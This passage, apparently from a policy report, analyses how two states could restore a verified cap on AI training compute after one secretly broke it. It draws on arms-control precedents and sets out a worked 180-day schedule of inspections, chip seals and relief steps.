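A will have to offer B something lasting, as Iran demanded of the United States, even though A may object that B cheated and deserves no guarantees. Perkovich (2016), in *Looking Back*, distinguishes between treating a dispute as a matter of compliance, in which the rule-breaker has to obey, and treating it as a bargain between equals. He thinks enforcement works if the violator changes its aims or if others can use force, and that otherwise the parties have to bargain. A cannot bomb B into compliance without unacceptable consequences, so it will have to bargain.

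A constitution that lets one government make a promise usually lets the next one withdraw it, and ratification does little to change this. The US Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. If B is an autocracy, its ruler may stay in power longer, but no court or parliament can make him keep the promise.

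Domestic legislation can slow an exit. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. Lawyers disagree about whether that restriction would hold up in court, and a president could bring troops home without formally leaving. A compute cap might be easier to protect by law, because A's companies do the training. If A makes it a crime to train a model with more than 1e26 FLOP, a new president who dislikes the agreement would still have to get the law repealed before a cautious company would start such a run. The president could decline to prosecute, but the company would still risk prosecution under a later government.

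A notice period for withdrawal helps only if inspections continue until its last day, and its terms need careful drafting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had only one day of notice left to serve. A and B should specify that a side that suspends or cancels its notice must give the full notice again if it later wants to leave.

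### Penalties, sealed chips and guarantors

An automatic penalty works only if it applies to both sides. In the Iran agreement, snapback could restore sanctions on Iran, but the United States faced no comparable penalty when it left. Mallard and Sabet note that the negotiators arguably designed the dispute procedure mainly for Iranian violations. Both sides used it mostly to express dissatisfaction. A and B could each deposit money with a third party, and either government would lose its deposit only after the verification body found that it had broken the agreement, not at the first alarm.

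Keeping B's surplus chips under seal protects B, which can recover them if A leaves, but it worries A, because B could also use them in a second breach. The sealed chips would add little to an open dash. B's 1,100,000 declared chips could pass the cap in 2.6 days on their own, and adding the 150,000 sealed chips would shorten that by about eight hours, to 2.3 days. The greater danger is that B secretly replaces the sealed chips with dummies and uses the real ones to rebuild its hidden site. A therefore gains more from good seals and surprise tests of the stored chips than from arguing over whether B must destroy them. The parties could also store the network switches and cables somewhere else, so that B would need weeks to reassemble a cluster.

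A third state could guarantee the whole agreement, but it may decide that keeping its promise is not worth it. Under the Locarno treaties of 1925, Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium and the demilitarised zone in the Rhineland. Germany sent troops into the zone in 1936, and neither guarantor acted against it. A promise to go to war is less believable than a supplier's promise to stop delivering parts for chip factories. The supplier would lose sales, but it could stop deliveries in the same week as a breach.

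### Libya, 2003–2011

None of these guarantees addresses B's fear that it will be easier to attack once it has complied. Libya is the usual example. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft and ships removed the nuclear equipment within months. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

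In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. In March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion. Iran's supreme leader mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment.

Their view that Gaddafi would have survived if he had kept the programmes is doubtful. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design, but it had not enriched any uranium and might never have built a weapon. It still had several tonnes of mustard gas in 2011, which did not deter NATO. A defender of the deal can add that the uprising began inside Libya and that Gaddafi had enjoyed seven years of trade and diplomatic recognition.

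But even a small chance that Libya had a nuclear bomb might have made NATO more cautious, and other leaders don't have to be certain of that to conclude that disarming is dangerous. Britain and the United States had offered Gaddafi better relations but made no lasting promise to leave him in power, so they could bomb him without breaking a guarantee. That makes the precedent worse for a government in B's position, because it shows that a deal covering only weapons and sanctions gives little protection.

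B would be in a stronger position than Libya because it would keep 1,100,000 working chips and its ordinary armed forces after giving up its surplus. A cannot credibly promise to stay out of every future conflict with B, but it could agree that an attack on B's territory would free B from the limits without a notice period. That would not stop an attack, but A would have to weigh the loss of the cap before launching one.

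### What a signal has to cost

B would claim to have changed whether or not it had, so A can learn only from an act that a state planning to cheat would be less willing to perform. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

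Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model with these payoffs:

| Outcome for one state | If it is sincere | If it plans to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats, the other complies | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It complies, the other cheats | −1 | −1 |

Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is sincere. For a sincere state, complying brings 2 points a third of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages zero. Cheating averages a third of a point, so two sincere states would both cheat.

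An earlier round with different stakes can prevent this. Let *t* be the chance that the other state is sincere, and *s* the stakes of the early round as a fraction of the main one. When *t* is below one half, sincere states comply in the early round and cheats do not, as long as *s* is in this range:

2*t* ≤ *s* ≤ 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

If the early round is worth less than this range, a cheat also complies so that it can exploit its partner later, when more is at stake, and if it is worth more, a sincere state finds the risk too great. With *t* at one in three, the early round must be worth 67–200% of the main one. With *t* at one in ten, which is plausible after a serious breach, the range narrows to 20–25%. B's opening gesture would then have to be fairly small, and the two governments could easily misjudge its size.

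In theory, a suitable first step exists no matter how low trust is. Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played the game for money with randomly chosen partners. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were sincere, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of sincere players cooperated most at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts. But when players started with a one-in-three chance of a sincere partner, 60–80% of the sincere pairs still failed to cooperate at those stakes. Signals helped, but low trust reduced cooperation more than the model predicts.

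### Announced unilateral steps

A and B may be unable to agree even on a first step. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way around this called "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small concession that the other can check, carries it out on the announced date, and invites the other to reciprocate without demanding it. It makes several such concessions before giving up, and it keeps enough strength to respond if the other side takes advantage.

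In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, so Kennedy's announcement was only one of the causes. Gorbachev had less success when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

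The American objection is the same as Kydd's condition, since a state that had finished its tests would lose little by pausing. Osgood wanted the first steps to be small for safety, but a step can be too small to prove anything. B could, for example, let inspectors into one of its largest declared clusters at any hour for 60 days. A could respond by keeping its runs below half the cap for the same period.

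### Acts that a cheat would avoid

Three acts by B would tell A more than a promise could.

| Act | What a cheat would lose | How B could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Confessing to unknown sites | Chips it could have used for the next run | Give up a small site to protect a larger one |
| Prosecuting those responsible | The loyalty and skills of the people it needs | Convict scapegoats, then pardon them |
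| Open access to staff | Control over what hundreds of people say | Coach or threaten them |

The value of a confession can be measured by the number of hidden chips it reveals. If the recount leaves room for 39,000 hidden chips and B then reveals a site with 20,000, it could still be hiding at most 19,000, and its shortest possible breakout time with hidden chips rises from 74 days to 152. The penalty-free period for correcting B's declaration should cover such a confession. Otherwise, B may delay confessing for as long as Moscow did over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

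Prosecution has an advantage as an opening step: B can begin before it trusts A at all, because the burden on B is the same whatever A does. But a trial is easy to stage, and Bowen (2021) points out in *Getting Your Message Across* that governments have an incentive to manipulate the information they send. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. The president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him, so other countries could not find out from him who else in Pakistan had known. B should therefore publish the evidence and let inspectors interview the defendants.

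Access to staff is probably the hardest of the three to fake, because one honest engineer can expose the deception. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has reformed and a 50% chance that it will keep cheating in 30% of years, with a 90% chance of being caught each time. An unreformed B would avoid being caught in 73% of years, so one clean year lowers A's estimate that B is unreformed from 50% to only 42%, and five clean years lower it to 17%. If a reformed government would allow private interviews 80% of the time and an unreformed one 10%, permission alone lowers the estimate from 50% to 11%. It would take more than six clean years to lower it that far. These percentages are invented, but routine compliance is weak evidence whenever a cheat also complies in most years.

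### An experiment on broken promises and lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested how people regain trust after someone has let them down. Their 262 participants, mostly aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds with what they believed was a partner in another room. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If they passed it, the sum tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return.

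The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a note falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, some participants received a promise to return $9 from then on, some an apology, some both, and some neither. The table shows how often participants passed the money in rounds three to six, calculated from the average earnings the paper reports.

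| Note before round three | No earlier lies | After lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% |
| Promise | 85% | 47% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% |

When the partner had not lied, a promise sped up the recovery, raising the share of participants who passed the money in round three by 58 percentage points. By round six the difference was only 7 points, because participants without a promise had seen the partner behave well and had begun to trust it anyway. When the partner had lied, the same promise had little effect in round three. The researchers estimated that, among participants who received no note before round three, 89% would pass the money in the long run if the partner had only been selfish, but 52% would if it had also lied.

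The apology made no significant difference, but it was short and written, with no explanation or offer to make up the loss. Other trust games give mixed results. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) found that an apology's effect depended on whether a promise came with it. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) found that a bare promise had about the same effect as no message, while messages in people's own words worked much better.

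B broke the cap and filed a false declaration, so its case resembles the case in the experiment that involved lies. This evidence suggests that a new promise from B would do little to restore confidence at first, and that B would have to rebuild it through its actions. A full explanation of the breach might help more than the experiment's apology did.

The results are weak evidence about states. The participants were anonymous students who could lose a few dollars, and the long-run figures extrapolate from a handful of rounds. Schweitzer and colleagues note that their design favoured recovery, because participants who kept the money still saw what their partner would have returned. A, by contrast, sees how B behaves only where inspectors can look. Governments also change, and A might listen to a new leader in B when it would not listen to the old one. The safest lesson for B is to admit a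 breach when the verification body first asks, since each false answer adds a lie to the violation.

### When a company broke the limit

If a company in B hid the chips without the government's knowledge, A needs to know whether B can control its companies, as well as whether it intends to comply. Under the articles on state responsibility, a private company's acts do not normally count as the state's own, but they do if the state adopts them. B therefore cannot punish the company but keep the forbidden model for its own use. The chips must be sealed, and the model must go through the same tests and supervised deletion as if the state had trained it.

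A Japanese case shows how badly a government's first inquiry can go. In 1985 a man who had worked on the deal reported that Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Japan's trade ministry asked the company, accepted its denial and took no further action until the United States pressed it in 1987. Police then arrested two managers, the parent company's two top executives resigned, and Japan increased the penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. Even so, in 1988 the US Congress imposed trade penalties on the companies involved.

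B would need to change at least three parts of its domestic system before A could accept its word.

B should first make it a crime to run an unregistered cluster or exceed the cap, because a government cannot prosecute a company for exceeding a limit that binds only states. The penalties should include prison terms for executives who order the violation and confiscation of the company's chips. Fines alone would be too weak. The 150,000 chips cost about $4.7 billion, so a $100 million fine would add about 2% to the price.

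Licensing would make a hidden site harder to build. Chip sellers would deliver only to licensed data centres and report the serial numbers. Electricity companies would ask for a licence before connecting a large new computing site, which should catch one that draws more than 100 megawatts. B should let the verification body test the system with fake applications, because A would learn more about B's licensing from the results than from the text of the law. In a similar test in 2007, investigators working for the US Congress set up a sham company and within 28 days obtained a licence to buy radioactive material.

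Staff should be able to report a hidden site directly to the verification body, because both the company and the ministry may want to bury the report. B's law should cancel any secrecy agreement that forbids this, and protect whistleblowers from dismissal and from charges of revealing state secrets. In a large project, a small increase in each person's willingness to report can greatly raise the chance that someone does. If 500 people know about a hidden site and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 39%. At 1% each, it is over 99%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures would be lower, but protecting whistleblowers would still take little effort compared with searching the country for warehouses.

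A can start to rely on B's word once B has used these laws against a company it would rather have protected. Until then, A should keep the extra inspections it would demand after a deliberate breach, but not the penalties. A's companies could also break the limits, so A should pass the same laws.

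## A worked schedule for a return to compute limits

States A and B could complete most of the return to compute limits in about 180 days. This schedule is only an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its dates depend on the figures already assumed for B's chips.

### Before day 0

Day 0 is the start of a freeze that inspectors can check. By then, both states should already have stopped training above the cap during negotiations and used that time to prepare. The 2015 Iran agreement also had a preparation period, which lasted 90 days according to the dates in Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Under the sequencing annex published by the EEAS, Western governments were to use that period to consult Iran on public guidance about which sanctions would be lifted.

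A and B need the same kind of groundwork. A should sign its orders on the cap and cloud access in advance and tell its cloud companies in writing what they may sell. Both states should settle the inspection rules, and the verification body should train 50 counting teams for each country.

### The schedule

A's relief starts when the confirmation in its row is complete, except on day 7, when both sides act at once.

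| Day | B's step | A's step | Who confirms | Time to confirm | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops moving chips; switches off the hidden site but keeps its files | Stops all training above 1e26 FLOP | Inspectors in both countries | 2 days | No relief starts |
| 2 | Files a new declaration, with 30 days to correct it | Declares all training above the cap since its suspension | Technical staff | 5 days, for completeness only | The day-7 exchange waits |
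| 7 | Lets inspectors seal and count the 150,000 chips and take custody of the forbidden model | Puts its cap back into force; opens cloud access to 30,000 H100-equivalents | Inspectors; B's cloud customers | 2 days | A closes the cloud access; the freeze continues |
| 10 | Opens its declared sites to the first count | Opens its own sites to the same count; raises cloud access to 60,000 | Counting teams | 3 weeks | Cloud access stays at 30,000; uncounted servers stay off |
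| 45 | Deletes the forbidden model | Deletes any model it trained above the cap | Inspectors, for the copies they can see | 1 day | The next tranche waits until the deletion |
| 60 | Hands over import records | Raises cloud access to 100,000 | Technical staff, using sellers' records | 4 weeks | Cloud access stays at 60,000 |
| 90 | Hands over factory and memory records | Sells B a first batch of 7,900 chips | Technical staff and visiting engineers | 60 days | Chip sales wait |
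| 166 | Opens its declared sites to a second count | Releases B's prepaid chip order, in batches of 7,900 | Counting teams | 2 weeks | A third party keeps the payment for the order |
| 180 | Reviews the cap with A | Reviews the cap with B | Technical staff supply estimates; the governments decide | 30 days | The cap stays at 1e26 |

Alongside these steps, inspectors search for undeclared sites every two weeks.

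### Why the steps fall where they do

The freeze comes first because B could erase the hidden site's files in an afternoon. The declarations follow two days later, so that B commits to an account before the inspectors arrive. Sealing, A's cap and the first cloud access all happen on day 7 because each takes only days to confirm and either side could quickly reverse its part.

The first count starts as soon as the teams finish at the hidden site, where 18,750 servers would take them about two days. They should begin with the largest declared sites, which could exceed the cap fastest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* discusses a similar order for bringing chips under monitoring: clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The paper acknowledges that a staged start gives states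 more chances to hide chips. The freeze in this schedule reduces that risk because moving any chip is already a violation.

The deletion is left until day 45 because inspectors need the model's files to test it and to rerun part of its training. Import records come next, since staff can check them quickly by serial number. B's factory records come later because they contain commercial secrets that B is unlikely to reveal before it receives something in return. Chip sales are the last relief to start because A cannot take back a delivered chip. The second count comes late because repeating the first one soon afterward would reveal little. The cap review comes last so that both governments can use six months of new evidence on training efficiency.

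Some of B's obligations continue after day 180. The seals stay on, and the extra searches continue until two counts taken at least six months apart agree and the other conditions for ending them are met.

B's longest wait for new relief is the 62 days between the third increase in cloud access and the first chip sale. The payment schedule under the 2013 interim deal with Iran left no more than about five weeks between instalments. An American official described those payments as "evenly distributed" across 180 days, according to The Jordan Times' *Iran gets first instalment of frozen assets — minister*. A can fill the gap by making cloud access renewable each month, so that B gets something every month for maintaining the freeze. The verification body would publish a monthly report, as the IAEA did in 2014, according to the Arms Control Association, and access would continue if the body reported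 that the freeze was holding.

Inspections should be most frequent where a breach could happen fastest. Under the interim deal, inspectors who had visited Iran's enrichment plants every few weeks gained daily access, according to The Iran Primer. They also began reviewing surveillance data daily to detect breaches sooner, and visited the Arak reactor site at least monthly, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension*. B's declared chips could pass the cap in under three days, so inspectors have to monitor them continuously. A small remainder of hidden chips would need months to pass it, so periodic searches for them are reasonable.

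### Inspectors find only 130,000 chips

Suppose the teams finish at the hidden site on day 9 and their count is 20,000 chips short of the expected 150,000. The missing chips may not exist, since the 150,000 figure could be wrong by almost 40,000.

Two records at the site can help show whether it had 150,000 chips or 130,000 during the forbidden run. Excluding cooling, 150,000 chips draw 105 megawatts at full load and 130,000 draw 91, so the meter readings should differ. The run would also have taken 96 days on 150,000 chips and 111 days on 130,000. If both records point to 150,000, somebody probably moved 20,000 chips out before the inspectors arrived.

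Those chips could finish a forbidden run in about 145 days. Inspectors searching every two weeks would complete ten searches in that time. The table uses an assumed one-in-five chance that each search finds the chips.

| Search interval | Searches within 145 days | Chance that all of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 10 | 11% |
| One month | 4 | 41% |
| Three months | 1 | 80% |

The real chances of a miss are probably higher, because a method that overlooks a building once is likely to overlook it again. In one test that *How to Catch a GPU* cites, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images missed only those smaller than 10 megawatts. All 20,000 chips would need about 20 megawatts in one building, but only about 7 megawatts per building if split among three, and a satellite search might miss all three. Inspectors should therefore change methods between searches, using electricity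 records one fortnight and staff interviews the next.

The 145 days also start when B switched the chips on, which may have been before the freeze. If B moved them 60 days before day 0 and began training at once, only 85 days remained on day 0. Inspectors should count from the earliest date B could have moved the chips.

They will also need generous inspection rights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a search every two weeks turned up one suspect building each time, they would need 26. Another rule in the draft would help by letting officials watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before a state must admit inspectors.

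A should hold cloud access at 30,000 H100-equivalents but continue to observe its own cap. Sealing 130,000 chips has already lengthened B's shortest hidden run from 19 days to 145, and the 20,000 chips still unaccounted for are below the suggested threshold of 32,000 for a material breach. B can reveal them without penalty until day 32. If inspectors have neither found nor explained them by day 150, A should not start selling chips, because a hidden run that began on day 0 would have finished on day 145.

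### A's legislature blocks the first chip sale

Suppose B has handed over its factory records, the verification body has confirmed them, and A's legislature then forbids the sale due on day 150. A's government cannot excuse itself by blaming the legislature, because international law treats both as organs of the same state.

B should learn of the problem early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips. Under that rule, B would expect a notice by day 136 and could ask for an explanation when none came.

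The grace period for late relief ends on day 164. B may then refuse the second count, due on day 166, but must leave the seals, cameras and routine inspections in place for at least 60 days. Refusal would leave both sides worse off. A would lose its check on whether chips had left the declared sites since the teams first counted them in the spring, and B could not earn the prepaid order.

A's government could offer something of similar value that it controls itself. The obvious substitute would be renting B another 7,900 chips, although B would want more than that because A can cut off rented chips at any time. The legislature might block the rental too.

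Holding the vote before day 0 would be safer. The legislature could approve the sale on condition that the verification body later confirms B's steps. If the legislature refused, B would find out before it had sealed any chips, and the governments could negotiate a different package. Legislators may dislike voting for relief while B is still in breach, but B would receive nothing unless it complied.

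The Iran agreement postponed the legislative votes on both sides. According to the EEAS text, Iran applied wider inspection rules provisionally and promised to seek parliamentary approval only later, when the United States was to ask Congress to repeal its sanctions. This made the agreement easier to start but left the lasting commitments unsecured.

Relief can arrive late even when nobody opposes it. The last payment to Iran under the interim deal was due on 20 July 2014. Iranian media reported its arrival on 9 August, after India had paid it through the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, according to Iran Watch (2014). A transfer that took the full 20 days would have exceeded a 14-day grace period, so A should start any payment about three weeks early.

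### A copy of the forbidden model turns up abroad

On day 130, journalists report that a laboratory in state C, which never joined the agreement, is running what looks like B's model. B deleted its own copy in front of inspectors on day 45.

To be able to check the claim, inspectors should record a digital fingerprint of the weights before the deletion, along with the model's answers to a secret set of questions. A matching fingerprint would identify an exact copy. If C's engineers had compressed the model or trained it further, the fingerprint would no longer match, and inspectors would have to compare answers, which provides weaker evidence.

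A's response should depend on when the copy left B. If it left before day 0 and B disclosed this in its declaration, B has kept to the schedule and relief should continue, because no relief depends on proof that every copy is gone. If B concealed the transfer, its declaration was false, and A should withhold the next tranche of relief. If the copy left after inspectors took custody on day 7, somebody defeated their controls, perhaps one of the inspectors, and all new relief should stop until the verification body finds out how it happened.

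Neither state can count on getting the copy back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly argues that governments cannot stop people using models released before the agreement's start date, but can stop large-scale further training. Adapting B's model might take 5e24 FLOP. Someone with 16 chips would need about 25 years, but C could do it in about two weeks with 10,000. A and B should therefore concentrate on C's large clusters, either offering C chips in return for monitoring or refusing to sell it any. They could also stop C from renting chips in their data centres.

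If the weights are public, A's laboratories can download them too, which removes most of B's advantage over A but increases the danger from misuse. That is a reason to bring the cap review forward. The same draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the governing council's approval. A temporary cap of 1e25 FLOP might block attempts to distil the model, which could take about 1.5e25 FLOP at the ratio seen in an early language model. But the cap would bind only A and B, so it would not stop C.

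### What moves when the assumptions change

B's lead is the time until A can legally train an equally capable model. In the base case, this is about eight months, assuming that training becomes ten times as efficient each year and the cap stays at 1e26. The base case also assumes that B's records reduce the possible error in the chip count from almost 40,000 to 7,900 by day 150.

| Assumption | Extra checks on B's use of the model end | Cap review on day 180 | Searches for hidden sites | First chip sale |
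|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Day 255 | Keep the cap until day 255 | Every two weeks, then monthly from day 150 | Day 150 |
| B's lead is 5 months | Day 143 | Lower the cap at once | As in the base case | Day 150 |
| B's lead is 18 months | Day 535 | Choose between a lower cap and A's chance to catch up | As in the base case | Day 150 |
| Count error falls to 7,900 by day 88 | Day 255 | As in the base case | Monthly from day 88 | About day 90 |
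| Count error is still 39,000 on day 150 | Day 255 | As in the base case | Every two weeks or more often | Postponed |

B's lead affects the end of the schedule but not its first five months, because inspectors have to seal the same chips and count the same servers either way. The tests before the deletion are the best chance to measure the lead, since afterwards A can only estimate it.

Keeping the cap until A catches up loses the same amount of protection at any rate of progress, because by then training has become five times as efficient. If the lead is 18 months, that loss is slow, and A may find the wait acceptable. If A's main fear is more capable models from either country, it should accept B's lead and lower the cap on day 180. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the equivalent cap would be about 3.2e25. The 7,900 chips that B might still be hiding could exceed that in 118 days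 instead of a year, so searches should again take place every two weeks.

The count error affects the middle of the schedule. If B had imported all its chips, sellers' records might settle the number by day 88, and A could start selling chips two months earlier. The second count should stay on day 166, because its value depends on the time since the first. If 39,000 chips remain in doubt, B could complete a hidden run in 74 days, and searching every two weeks would allow only five chances to catch it. Searching weekly would bring the number back to ten. A should also postpone the chip sales, because it could not tell whether it was replacing chips that B had given up or adding to chips that B had kept.

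### Checks for a real proposal

An outsider could test a published proposal with these questions:

1. Does it give a quantity and a date for each step? The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI, which VOA reported, fails this check.
2. Who confirms each step, and can they do it now? *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on chips or devices that still need research. A sound proposal uses at least two layers for its most important steps, including one that is ready, such as staff interviews.
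3. Would inspectors find a violation, and could somebody stop it, before a forbidden run ended? A monthly inspection is useless against a run that takes 19 days.
4. How many days of warning does the error in the chip count leave? An error of 3% in B's acquisitions leaves only 74.
5. What would each side have lost if the other walked out on any given date? If B walked out on day 100 of the schedule above, A could close the cloud access within hours. If A walked out, B would have revealed its sites and import records but would still own the sealed chips.
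6. Which steps need a legislature, a bank or a private company to cooperate, and what replaces a step that one of them blocks?
7. Does any relief depend on proving that something does not exist? For Iran's promise not to reprocess nuclear material, the Arms Control Association cited a letter from Iran and an IAEA report that covered two named facilities. A proposal can ask for that kind of evidence about B's model, but not for proof that no copy survives.
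8. Can inspectors check the injured side's return as well? A's promise to respect its cap is worth little to B if B's inspectors cannot enter A's data centres.
9. When do the extra duties end? The text published by the EEAS allowed "Transition Day" to come before the eight years were up if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The chance of an earlier end rewards the inspected state for cooperating.
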